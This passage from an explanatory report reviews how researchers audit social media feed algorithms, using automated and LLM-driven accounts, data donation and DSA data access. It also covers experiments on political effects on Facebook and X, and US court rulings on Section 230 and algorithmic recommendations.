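Chance explains a lot of the difference between accounts' feeds, however. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* found that two accounts that did exactly the same things got videos whose hashtags overlapped by only 10% on average. The similarity was 35% in an earlier audit. The more the feeds of identical accounts vary, the more accounts a researcher needs to tell a real difference from chance.

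The choice of measure can also change the result. When the same team compared accounts in the United States with accounts elsewhere, location had an enormous effect by one measure and a moderate effect by another. The stricter measure was the proportion of hashtags that two videos share. By that measure, the American accounts' feeds were generally about ten times as similar to one another as to feeds in other countries. The looser measure counted two videos as similar if they had even one hashtag in common, and it put similarity at 80–90% within the United States and about 65% across countries.

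Audit accounts are also hard to keep running. TikTok banned five of the team's accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards, and it banned accounts in Italy so quickly that the team could not run the audit there. When the researchers requested the accounts' data from TikTok, the viewing histories were almost exactly right, but most likes and follows were missing. Ordinary accounts used only through the website had the same gaps, while likes and follows made in the app were not missing, so the cause seems to be the browser rather than the automation.

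Researchers often hide that their accounts are fake so that platforms treat them like any other account. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) discusses the legal risk this creates.

### Automating the clicks

Many audit accounts follow a fixed script, such as liking every video with a certain hashtag. Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025), in *AutoLike*, designed software that learns by trial and error which actions steer TikTok towards a chosen subject. It runs the app on an Android phone. For each video, it takes these steps:

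1. It copies the video's link, downloads the description and transcribes the sound.
2. A language model estimates how closely the text matches the chosen topic and how negative it is.
3. The software likes, watches, bookmarks, reposts or skips the video, then scrolls to the next one.
4. It gets a reward based on how close the next video is to the target, and gradually favours the actions that earn the most.

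The researchers tested only a simplified version, without the learning. The full system would have needed thousands of videos for each setting, with each thousand taking at least eight hours, and TikTok sometimes stopped accounts it suspected of being bots. The simplified version liked videos that the language model judged to be on the target subject and skipped the rest. Each run lasted at least 100 videos and continued until the software had liked four of the last ten. The software then skipped 50 more to see whether the feed stayed on the subject. The researchers did seven of these runs and one control run in which the software only scrolled.

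The feed showed about three times as many pet videos as the control and twice as many sports videos. Aiming for sad videos on any subject made no clear difference, but aiming for sad videos about mental health doubled their number compared with the control. By the end of the run, the feed had shown three times as many.

These results depend on how well the software recognises a subject. When the researchers checked 126 videos by hand, it had judged the topic correctly for 81% and the sentiment for 78%. Half of those videos were about mental health, which makes the task easier than in an ordinary feed. The software wrongly flagged about 26% of the other half as being about mental health. If only one video in ten were about mental health, nearly three-quarters of the flagged videos would be false alarms at the same error rates. Le and colleagues used a stricter threshold in the run on sad mental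 health videos, which should have reduced the problem.

The same software also chose which videos to like and counted the results, so some of the measured increase may be TikTok recommending more of the videos the software misclassified. The multiples are rough because each target had only one run and identical accounts varied so much. The experiment is decent evidence that likes can steer TikTok's feed, but weak evidence of how strongly they do.

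### AI agents as users

Researchers have also begun to let language models run audit accounts, hoping the accounts will behave more like people. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* describes a 2024 audit of X in which each account had one of 14 invented characters, with an age, home town, education and political outlook drawn from American census and survey data. Each account browsed eight times a day for about ten minutes, splitting its time equally between the For You and Following feeds. OpenAI's GPT-4o read each post in character and decided whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

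The design separates how a user behaves from who the user appears to be. All the accounts for one character used the same instructions, but some showed X a different age, location or gender. A systematic difference between these groups must come from how X responds to those details. This effect is hard to isolate in ordinary audits of real people, because 25-year-olds and 60-year-olds also behave differently.

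The changed details had little effect when averaged over all the characters. For individual characters, 26 of 252 comparisons were statistically significant, about twice as many as chance would produce, and the effects went in both directions. An audit that reported only averages would have missed this. But each comparison used at most 20 accounts per group, so the individual results are unreliable.

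The researchers planned 1,120 accounts, but verification failures left them with 826, which were active for an average of 13 days. The agents opened the replies to 57% of posts and liked 5.8%, whereas real users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1%. The researchers had instructed the agents to act on at least one post in every five. This high engagement matters little when comparing groups of agents that share the same habits, but it makes the results a poor estimate of what typical users see.

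The researchers used a language model to label political and polarising tweets. They checked its labels against 200 tweets labelled by hand but gave no accuracy score.

In *PersonaAct*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained their agents to imitate particular people. They recorded 1,719 videos watched by two volunteers, used an AI to interview each volunteer about their habits, and trained a model to predict how long each would watch a video.

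| | Volunteer A | Volunteer B |
|---|---|---|
| Median time spent on a video | 5.0 seconds | 7.3 seconds |
| Average error of an untrained model | 6.7 seconds | 19.1 seconds |
| Average error after training | 5.1 seconds | 19.1 seconds |

Volunteer B watched a few videos for several minutes, which inflates the average error. Training reduced the percentage error for both volunteers. But the agent's typical error is still as long as a typical view, so it imitates a person only loosely.

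Zhao and colleagues ran the agents on three Chinese video apps. After 800 videos on Bilibili, the variety of subjects in the feed had fallen by 20% for one agent and 40% for the other. In a separate test, they reversed the agents' tastes after 400 videos, so that each lingered on videos it would previously have skipped. They scored how much the mix of subjects changed, from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete change. The scores ranged from 0.11 on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, to 0.34 on Bilibili.

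The test had no matching account that kept its old tastes, so some of the change may be ordinary turnover in the feed. Kaplan and colleagues' TikTok study avoided this problem by using copied accounts, and a good comparison like this is more useful than a lifelike agent.

### Recording real people's feeds

Researchers need data from real people's feeds to establish how many people see betting videos, because even lifelike audit accounts can't show this. One way to get the data is through donation, in which users request their own records from a platform, as European privacy law allows, and pass them on. Le and colleagues report that Zannettou and colleagues collected the records of 347 TikTok users this way and could measure how often people pressed "like" and how much of each video they watched.

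Donated records come from natural behaviour and can cover past months. But a researcher can't rerun Ana's month to see what would have happened if she had skipped the axe videos. The records also contain only what the platform includes, which can be incomplete, as the missing likes on TikTok show.

Browser extensions let researchers experiment on real people's feeds, as Milli and colleagues did on Twitter and Mozilla did on YouTube. An extension records what the website shows, but it doesn't work inside a phone app. Guo and colleagues captured phone screens instead for their study of regret, but from only 17 people.

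Both methods depend on volunteers, who may differ from other users, and people with a gambling problem may be especially reluctant to share their feeds. Neither method shows which posts the platform considered but left out.

### What published code leaves out

X's published code explains how the company combines its predictions about a post, but a researcher couldn't use the code alone to work out Ana's feed. They would also need:

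- the trained model, meaning the enormous set of numbers that turns her past actions into predictions
- her past actions, such as what she liked and how long she paused
- the posts available when she opened the app
- the settings in force at that moment, including any experiment she was part of.

The weights that X published in August 2026 are not the trained weights inside the model. To learn why the model makes a particular prediction, a researcher would need the trained weights and probably the training data too.

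*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* argues that outsiders can't verify released code without the model's weights, production data and surrounding systems, and that reading code can't reveal many of the patterns auditors look for. One example is the mismatch Epstein and colleagues found between users' values and the posts X's ranking favoured. A programmer could read the weight on replies without suspecting that it might cause this mismatch.

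### What platforms' own reports leave out

Meta's quarterly report on widely viewed Facebook posts names only the 20 most viewed posts, links, domains and Pages. If Facebook showed a betting video to 50,000 people who were trying to quit gambling, those views would be far too few to put the video on the list.

The report also counts every view of a reshared post as a view of the original. If Ana sees a stranger's article because her cousin reshared it, the article's total goes up by one, but readers can't tell how many of its views came through friends. Meta checks the figures internally and acknowledges in its guide that no outside party has reviewed them.

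The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to publish more. Each year, they must assess the risks their services create and pay for an independent audit. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call the results "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand", and describe an AI tool they helped to build for searching them. The tool can't find figures that a company left out. Some of the most useful numbers about Facebook's feed, including those from the test of 20% more or fewer friends' posts, became public through the antitrust trial.

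### Asking platforms for data

Researchers used to get a good deal of data without going to court. Twitter withdrew free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking public posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). A British expert taskforce concluded in September 2026 that researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

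X now charges for access to its data, which limits what a university can study even when the posts are public. Platforms have told European regulators that their data are too sensitive to entrust to researchers, but they regularly sell such data. Katrin Weller, a social media researcher at the German institute GESIS, made this point in a keynote that Bruns (2026) wrote up in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

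The loss of CrowdTangle and Twitter's data service made it harder to study what people post and how it spreads. It had less effect on research into how the feed works, because these tools supplied posts and reaction counts but no record of what each person's feed had shown.

Article 40 of the DSA could give researchers that record. It applies to services with at least 45 million users in the EU. *Finally, Access* (Ohme and Seiling, 2026) describes the two routes it creates. Under Article 40(12), researchers apply directly to the platform for public data. Article 40(4) covers private data, including exposure logs, which are records of what the platform showed to whom.

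Exposure logs include posts that people saw and ignored, so they would be better evidence than Bluesky's public records. With logs for a random sample of users, a researcher could count how many people kept getting betting videos after rejecting them. Outside researchers never had data this good from Facebook when its feed was based on friends.

Getting the logs is difficult. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect personal data and ask only for what they need to study a "systemic risk" to the EU, such as harm to children or elections. For private data, they must also belong to a research institution and show that public data wouldn't be enough. They must apply separately for each platform. A national regulator decides, usually Ireland's, because most of the big platforms have their European headquarters there.

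Applicants also have to ask for data they have never seen. Platforms must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but the rules on EUR-Lex don't require these to be exhaustive. Weller called the catalogues published so far highly superficial. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that the law never defines "data", which lets platforms interpret it narrowly as aggregated, ready-made datasets. A table of average viewing times, for example, would not show a researcher what individual gamblers saw.

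Researchers have been able to apply for platforms' private data since 29 October 2025, according to RPC's *Enhanced access to platform data under new rules* (2026). By May 2026 they had filed almost 50 requests but obtained no data (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) published lessons from their rejected request in *If at first you don’t succeed* to help later applicants. In mid-September, Bruns reported that regulators still had not approved any applications.

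Researchers have also asked for the results of platforms' own experiments. Exposure logs could show that people who see many betting videos gamble more, but those people may see the videos because they already gamble. A platform can withhold the videos from a randomly chosen group, as Instagram did with Reels, to test whether the videos increase gambling.

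## Effects on political exposure and opinion

Researchers have run randomized experiments to test whether feeds change people's politics. Reordering posts from the accounts a person follows leaves their choice of sources intact, whereas adding strangers' posts partly replaces it. Most studies have either tested reordering alone or compared feeds that differ in both ways, so they provide limited evidence about the effect of adding strangers' posts.

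### Friends as a political filter

People tend to befriend others like themselves, so a friend-based feed can be politically one-sided before any software ranks it. Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015), in *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, studied this among 10.1 million American users. They compared the news that people's friends shared, the part of it that News Feed showed, and the part that people clicked on. They did not change the pool of posts or their order.

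Facebook's own researchers found that friends shared substantially less news from the other political side. Ranking reduced users' exposure to it further, but users' own choices limited exposure more than ranking did, a conclusion that suited the company.

However, Pacific Standard's *Facebook Provides Opportunities to Learn How the Other Side Thinks* reported that, on average, more than 20% of the friends who stated a political affiliation belonged to the opposing party. *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook* (2015) also noted that much of what people see and share comes from friends they interact with less often. A formula like EdgeRank, which favours the friends Ana interacts with most, may therefore hide posts from some of the friends most likely to show her something new.

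In 2020, the median American user got 50.4% of their content on Facebook from politically like-minded sources and 14.7% from sources on the other side, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms in 2020 Election*. Only a small part of this content was political, and the 50.4% includes posts such as a like-minded friend's holiday photos.

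*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) describes an experiment with 23,377 users that cut exposure to like-minded sources by about a third. Facebook's feed still drew on people's connections at the time, so the experiment changed how prominent some connections were but not the pool of connections itself. Participants saw more from sources with opposing politics and less uncivil language. The experiment had no detectable effect on eight measures of their attitudes, including how extreme their views were and whether they believed false claims.

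### Facebook and Instagram in date order

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023) describes another 2020 experiment by the collaboration between Meta and academics that removed reshares from some feeds. The researchers gave some consenting Facebook or Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the ranked one. On Facebook, this changed the order of posts, and therefore which ones people reached before they stopped scrolling, but not the set of posts that could appear.

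People with chronological feeds spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political content. Iyer gives the shares of Facebook content that came from each political side, which leave the remainder in the last row:

| Source of content | Ranked feed | Chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Politically like-minded | 53.7% | 48.1% |
| The other side | 20.7% | 18.7% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 33.2% |

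Compared with the chronological feed, the ranked feed showed people more content from both political sides and less from the middle. Switching to the chronological feed increased the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds but cut uncivil content by almost half.

After three months, the researchers found no significant change in political knowledge, in how far apart people were on issues, or in affective polarisation (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other). The experiment is good evidence that putting posts in date order for one election season has little effect on the opinions of people who already use Facebook. It did not test the effect of strangers' posts, because Facebook's ranked feed contained so few of them.

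There are two other reasons for caution. Facebook's emergency measures may have made the ranked feed unusually strict about untrustworthy sources. And Milli and colleagues point out that changing one reader's feed can't show what happens when ranking changes what everyone writes. If angry posts get more readers, Ana's friends may learn to write angrier posts, and she will see those in a chronological feed too.

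### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on a feed that contained many strangers' posts. The researchers recruited active American users of X through the polling company YouGov in July 2023 and randomly assigned each to the For You feed or the chronological Following feed. Participants earned $2.50 if they kept to their assigned feed and returned for a second survey. The experimental period averaged seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed both surveys.

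X was not involved in the study. The experiment changed the pool of posts and their order at the same time, because For You adds posts from strangers and reorders the rest.

About a quarter of the participants had been using Following before the study, and the rest had been using For You, X's default. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of switching the algorithm on for the 1,206 people who started on Following, and the effect of switching it off for the 3,759 who started on For You.

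| Outcome | Stayed on Following | Switched to For You | Effect of switching on, in points | Effect of switching off, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republican priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Expressed anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 | −0.8 |
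| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| Followed a political activist | 12.0% | 14.4% | +2.3 | −0.7 |

Switching the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect on every outcome in the table except following activists, where the effect narrowly missed the usual threshold. Switching it off had no significant effect on any of them.

The Republican priorities were issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. Each person could score 0, one third, two thirds or 1, so the 4.7-point rise is a change in the average score. The true effect could plausibly be from 0.7 to 8.7 points.

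The researchers also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Switching on the algorithmic feed moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. If opinions followed a bell curve, that would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. This is a small change for one person, but it came from seven weeks on an ordinary setting that most users already had.

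People adopted more conservative positions on current issues, but partisanship and affective polarisation (dislike of the other party) did not change in either group. The researchers suggest that party loyalties are too rigid to shift within a few weeks.

The effects also seem to have been concentrated among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' opinions barely changed. The sample was too small to establish this reliably.

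Switching off seems to have had less effect than switching on. The group that switched off was three times as large, so a small sample probably doesn't explain why its result missed statistical significance. Its index moved by only 0.017 standard deviations, in the conservative direction. A reversal as large as 0.12 would almost certainly have been detected.

### How follows preserve a model's choices

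Gauthier and colleagues begin their proposed explanation with what For You showed people. Some participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds.

| Share of posts | Following | For You |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
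| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

The algorithm shifted the political balance of posts, but the For You feed still contained almost twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones, in a sample with more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans. The biggest political change was that people saw far fewer posts from news organisations.

Adding strangers' posts could account for most of that drop. If strangers supplied half of the posts in For You, as Twitter's 2023 figure implies, and none of those posts came from news organisations, the share of news would fall from 26.7% to about 13% even if X treated the outlets people followed as before. The actual share was 11.3%. The strangers' half probably contained some news, so X may also have ranked followed outlets lower, but the experiment can't separate the two causes.

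Participants who switched to For You became more likely to follow conservative activists, with no comparable change for liberal accounts or news outlets. If Ana uses For You for a few weeks and follows an activist after seeing their post about crime, that activist's posts will keep appearing when she switches back to Following. Her Following feed will then seem to reflect only her own choices, even though it includes an account she found through a model's recommendation.

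The researchers checked this by comparing participants' chronological feeds at the end of the study. Among people who had started on Following, the share of posts from conservative accounts in these feeds was 9 percentage points higher for those assigned to For You than for those who stayed on Following. The two groups had shown no such difference before the study.

This is the strongest evidence that a model's recommendations become part of the follow graph. It also explains why switching from For You to Following might have so little effect. Someone who has used For You for years keeps the accounts it helped them find, so switching only partly removes its influence. The Meta experiment also found no effect on attitudes when it switched ranking off, but its participants had long had ranked feeds, so the result can't establish that Facebook's ranking never influenced anyone.

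The evidence for each step is weaker than the evidence for the overall effect. The researchers had lists of followed accounts for only 556 of the people who started on Following, so a 3.7-point rise in the share who followed any conservative account amounts to about ten people. The 9-point difference in the chronological feeds could plausibly be as small as 2.6 points or as large as 15.5.

Follows are also a better explanation for why opinions might persist than for why they changed in the first place. More people seem to have changed their minds than began following a conservative account, so some must have responded directly to posts in For You. No participant switched For You on and then off again, so the researchers inferred persistence by comparing two groups of people, one of which had chosen Following before the study.

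Those people were older, more often white and university-educated, and used X more for news. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results. But people who seek out the Following tab may care more about controlling what they see, and may react differently to losing that control. The surveys did not measure how much people cared about this control.

Even so, the change in which accounts people followed probably came more from the wider pool of posts than from ranking. Reordering posts from accounts people already follow rarely shows them a new account to follow. It can do so when those accounts repost strangers, but chronological feeds show reposts too.

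Reordering posts can change affective polarisation, which switching between X's two feeds had not. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Piccardi and colleagues produced this change by using a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down within X's ranked feed. The posts available to each reader came from the same ranked feed, so the effect came from their order.

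The direction of the change on X may not generalize to other platforms. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, said that the algorithm promotes engaging political posts, which happened to be more conservative in this setting. The same design could favour the left elsewhere. The experiment also predates X's current ranking system.

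### The 2022 midterm elections

An experiment with real users can measure opinions, but audit accounts make it easier to vary whom a user follows. In *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025) asked how much Twitter's algorithm mattered compared with the accounts a user followed.

The researchers created 20 Twitter accounts, each initially following one candidate for the U.S. Senate. Half then followed accounts that their existing connections had retweeted, and the other half followed accounts from Twitter's "Who to Follow" suggestions. None of them liked or posted anything, so Twitter had little information about them besides whom they followed. In November 2022, the researchers recorded the first 50 tweets in each account's ranked and chronological feeds twice a day. Twitter's restrictions left gaps in the data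 for two accounts, so the results cover 18.

The researchers scored each tweet's author from −1 for the left to +1 for the right. Having a right-leaning network instead of a left-leaning one moved the average score by 1.54. Switching from the chronological to the ranked feed moved it right by 0.12 for accounts with left-leaning networks, and by small amounts for the others. The choice of whom to follow therefore mattered about 13 times as much as the switch, even though the switch changed both the pool of tweets and their order.

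Some of the 0.12 shift may reflect a drop in political content rather than a political tilt. The ranked feed showed left-leaning accounts fewer tweets about the election. If it replaced them with tweets about films or football, whose authors score close to zero, the average would move right even if the number of conservative tweets stayed the same.

The researchers also counted how often a browsing session contained at least one tweet about a false or unsupported election rumour, or at least one link to an unreliable website.

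| Accounts' network | Rumour, chronological | Rumour, ranked | Unreliable link, chronological | Unreliable link, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 2.5% | 0.4% | 28.8% | 5.8% |
| Neutral | 2.6% | 6.0% | 43.8% | 32.3% |
| Right-leaning | 14.2% | 28.3% | 92.5% | 27.1% |

Accounts with right-leaning networks saw rumours far more often than the other two groups, even in a chronological feed. The ranked feed doubled the right-leaning group's exposure. The changes for the other groups were too small to distinguish from chance.

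Most links to unreliable websites, by contrast, came through social ties. The ranked feed showed fewer of them mainly because it showed far fewer links of any kind. Among the links it showed, the unreliable share rose from 3.8% to 9.0% for left-leaning accounts and from 11% to 20% for neutral ones, with no detectable change for right-leaning accounts. A platform could therefore improve its record on unreliable websites by suppressing links, while rumours without links continued to spread.

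Twitter had suggested the accounts that half of the audit accounts followed, so this audit does not simply compare human choice with software. In an earlier audit that Duskin and colleagues summarise, networks built from Twitter's suggestions were less politically uniform, and less likely to share false election stories, than networks built from friends' retweets. A model's suggestions can therefore give people a more politically varied network than they would build by following their friends' friends.

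### Who gained visibility on Twitter

Twitter's ranked feed in early 2023 favoured right-leaning accounts, but probably not because of their politics as such. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) reached this conclusion in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* by reanalysing the feeds that Milli and colleagues had collected, so the comparison again combined changes in the pool of posts with changes in their order.

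Regardless of who was reading, the ranked feed showed right-leaning accounts more often than the reader's follows would predict, and left-leaning accounts less often. Democrats saw about twice as many right-leaning accounts as expected, though they followed few to begin with.

The researchers then matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones. Musk, who had bought Twitter four months earlier, appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of these 376 people and in the ranked feeds of 179. Most of the other accounts that appeared in many more people's ranked feeds than chronological ones were provocative commentators or entertainment accounts. The Associated Press, the New York Times, Reuters and the BBC's world news account were among those that appeared in far fewer.

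Accounts did better in the ranked feed if they posted more tweets that stirred up conflict, or if Musk had replied to or retweeted them. Both were more common among right-leaning accounts. Once Efstratiou and colleagues controlled for these and other differences, such as verification and the use of links, right-leaning accounts no longer had an advantage, but left-leaning accounts still lost visibility compared with neutral ones.

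These findings are correlations, and Musk may have replied to accounts that were already gaining attention. The labels for which tweets stirred up conflict also came from a language model. Still, engagement ranking alone does not easily explain the pattern. If attention from Musk, the platform's owner, did put accounts into more feeds, some of the apparent political bias came from his habits and is specific to that platform.

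The chronological feeds were more divided by party than the ranked feeds. On a scale where 0 means that people's feeds have accounts in common regardless of party and 1 means that they have accounts in common only within the same party, the chronological feeds scored 0.15 and the ranked feeds 0.06. Ranking showed Democrats and Republicans more of the same accounts, partly because it showed Musk's account to so many of them.

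### X during the 2024 election

When an account follows nobody, every recommended post comes from a stranger, so its feed shows what a model recommends without any ties to guide it. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara included such accounts in an audit of X during the 2024 presidential election, which Duskin and colleagues and Efstratiou and colleagues both describe. These accounts' feeds leaned slightly to the right. Across all 120 audit accounts, right-leaning accounts gained most from having their posts shown to people who didn't follow them, although an audit account's own network still had a large influence on what it saw.

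This audit comes closer than the others to isolating posts from accounts a user doesn't follow. But few real users follow nobody, and a political lean in such an account's feed could reflect what was popular on X during the campaign as well as what the ranking promoted.

*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* also found a rightward tilt, using data from the weeks after polling day. The table shows the share of the Following feed that each kind of content made up, and how much larger or smaller that share was in For You. An asterisk marks differences that chance could explain.

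| Content | Share of Following | Change in For You, all agents | Left-leaning agents | Right-leaning agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |

These are relative changes, so right-leaning content went from 14.9% of posts to about 18.4%. X showed more of it to both groups. If the algorithm only gave people more of what they already agreed with, left-leaning agents should have seen more left-leaning content instead.

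As the study acknowledges, For You differs from Following in both its pool of posts and their order. X also influenced the Following feed. Before the audit began, each agent chose accounts to follow from a page of X's suggestions, and it could follow more as it browsed. The 14.9% may therefore already reflect some of X's influence. If so, comparing the two feeds understates how much X shaped what the agents saw.

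The Nature experiment, the two audits of 2024 and the reanalysis of Milli's data all found a rightward tilt on the same platform, Twitter, after Musk bought it. But the midterm audit took place within weeks of the purchase, and Twitter's own researchers had found an advantage for right-leaning politicians and news sources before the purchase. Musk's ownership may have strengthened the tilt, but it can't be the whole explanation.

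### A simulation of new ties and strangers' posts

A simulation can easily change Ana's ties without changing what else she sees, which is hard to do on a real platform. In *Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (2026), Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues compared two ways of widening a social circle. Their 100 users were language models with opinions about remote work, and each had about five ties.

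One version of the simulation added 200 ties at the start. The other left the ties unchanged and showed each post to four extra users who had no tie to its author. The researchers chose these numbers so that both versions would deliver about the same number of additional messages. In both versions, they chose the matches based on either shared connections or a mixture of shared connections and similar opinions.

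Polarisation here means how widely opinions are spread, from 0 if everyone agrees to 1 if half the users are at each extreme. It ended at 0.64 with no recommendations. Recommending new ties or strangers' posts raised it by 0.05 to 0.12. When the researchers stopped each run after the same total number of messages, the levels were 0.68 to 0.69 with new ties and 0.68 to 0.72 with strangers' posts. Some of the original increase had therefore come from users receiving more messages.

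The simulation shows that a tie need not be safer than a recommended post if the same rule picks both, but it can't show how people would respond. The language models often became more extreme whatever they read. After a message from the opposing side, they moved further towards their own side in 27–40% of cases, depending on the model. They also had no memory, accepted every suggested tie and read every post, whereas real people can ignore strangers and may trust a cousin more than a stranger.

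### Ties, strangers' posts and platforms

On both Facebook and Twitter, political one-sidedness in what people saw came mainly from their friends and the accounts they followed, and chronological feeds separated people by party more than ranked feeds did. A feed that returned to friends' choices would probably bring back some of this one-sidedness. It would also show people more from many of the news organisations they had chosen to follow but saw less often in the For You feed.

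In the midterm audit, rumours reached accounts through both their ties and the ranked feed. Ties produced the large difference in exposure between left-leaning and right-leaning accounts, and the ranked feed then increased exposure for the group already seeing rumours. In 2020, however, Facebook's ranked feed reduced exposure to untrustworthy sources. Whether ranking helps or harms accuracy therefore depends on what a company designs it to favour or suppress.

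The shift in opinion on X is the hardest effect to attribute to a cause. It followed the addition of strangers' posts, but ranking changed at the same time, and its conservative direction depended on the platform and the period. The Meta experiment only switched ranking off, and switching off had no detectable effect on X either, so Facebook's null result doesn't show that Facebook is safer. A fair comparison would require switching recommendations on for Facebook users who had never had them.

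A platform could use three feeds to separate the effect of ranking posts from the effect of choosing whose posts are eligible. The first would show posts from followed accounts in date order, the second would rank those same posts, and the third would add posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, using the same ranking. The difference between the first two would measure the effect of ranking, and the difference between the last two would measure the effect of a model replacing the user's selection of sources. New users would be the best participants, because existing users may already follow many accounts that the platform suggested over the years.

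## Who is legally responsible for what a feed shows

Suppose a stranger posts a video falsely claiming that the bakery on Ana's street poisoned a child, and the bakery loses half its customers. The bakery can sue the stranger for defamation if it can identify them. If Ana's cousin reshared the video, she chose to pass it on, but no friend makes that choice when a model recommends the video to 50,000 people who live nearby. American courts disagree about whether the law should treat the recommendation as the platform's own choice.

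### Why the cousin is rarely liable

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents American courts from treating a "provider or user of an interactive computer service" as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A newspaper that prints a reader's false letter can be liable for it, but a website that hosts the same words usually can't. The website is still responsible for anything it writes itself.

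The words "or user" in Section 230 also protect Ana's cousin. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), California's Supreme Court applied the law to a woman who had reposted someone else's article. So the bakery usually can't sue the cousin for resharing the video, unless she added a false claim of her own. In a friend-based feed, she was accountable to Ana and the family for what she shared, but rarely legally liable.

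### Whose speech is a recommendation?

For years, courts treated recommending a post as part of publishing it. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), victims of Hamas attacks and their relatives argued that Facebook's algorithms had helped Hamas by suggesting its content and supporters to interested users. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the claim because publishers have always arranged and distributed other people's words. The Supreme Court heard a similar case about YouTube in 2023 but decided it without ruling on Section 230.

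The Third Circuit broke with this approach on 27 August 2024 in *Anderson v. TikTok*. Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old in Pennsylvania, had died after trying the "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. Her mother sued TikTok, alleging that its algorithm had put a video of the challenge on Nylah's For You page. A lower court dismissed the case under Section 230, and the Third Circuit reversed that decision in three steps:

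1. The Supreme Court had recently written, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, that platforms engage in their own speech when they compile other people's posts according to their own standards.
2. If a compilation is the platform's own speech under the First Amendment, it is also the platform's own speech under Section 230.
3. Section 230 protects platforms only from claims about other people's speech, so it didn't protect TikTok from a claim about its recommendation.

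The court therefore considered the recommendation TikTok's own "expressive activity", in a passage of the ruling quoted by TeachPrivacy, a privacy law blog. The court allowed the case to continue but did not decide whether TikTok was to blame for Nylah's death.

The judges stressed that TikTok had promoted the video without a specific request from Nylah. If she had found it by searching, they wrote, TikTok might have looked more like a repository of other people's videos. They did not discuss accounts a user follows. A follow is also a request, so a court could extend the same reasoning to protect a platform that only delivers posts from followed accounts.

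Goldman (2024), in *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit*, argued that holding "the wrong entities" liable does not serve justice, and noted that the challenge is older than TikTok. McBrien (2024), in *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning*, supported the outcome but not the court's reasoning. McBrien, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which campaigns for privacy, argued that Section 230 didn't apply because the claim was about how TikTok had designed its algorithm.

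Other courts have kept to the older approach. In February 2025, the Fourth Circuit dismissed a case in which the daughter of a man killed in the 2015 Charleston church shooting argued that Facebook's algorithm had helped radicalise the killer. That July, a New York appeals court voted 3–2 to dismiss claims against several platforms over the 2022 shooting at a Buffalo supermarket. The majority added that if the recommendations were the platforms' own speech, the First Amendment would protect them anyway.

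The bakery could therefore get further in Pennsylvania than in New York. It would still have to prove the rest of its case, including that the platform was at fault.

### The question *Moody* left open

*Moody* concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how platforms could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court treated enforcing content rules, such as a ban on hate speech, as expression, but said in a footnote that it was not addressing feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online". Justice Amy Coney Barrett separately asked whether the First Amendment protects an algorithm that just shows people what it predicts they will like. Daily Journal's *Is an algorithmic feed speech* reads this scepticism as a sign that the Court may not protect personalised feeds.

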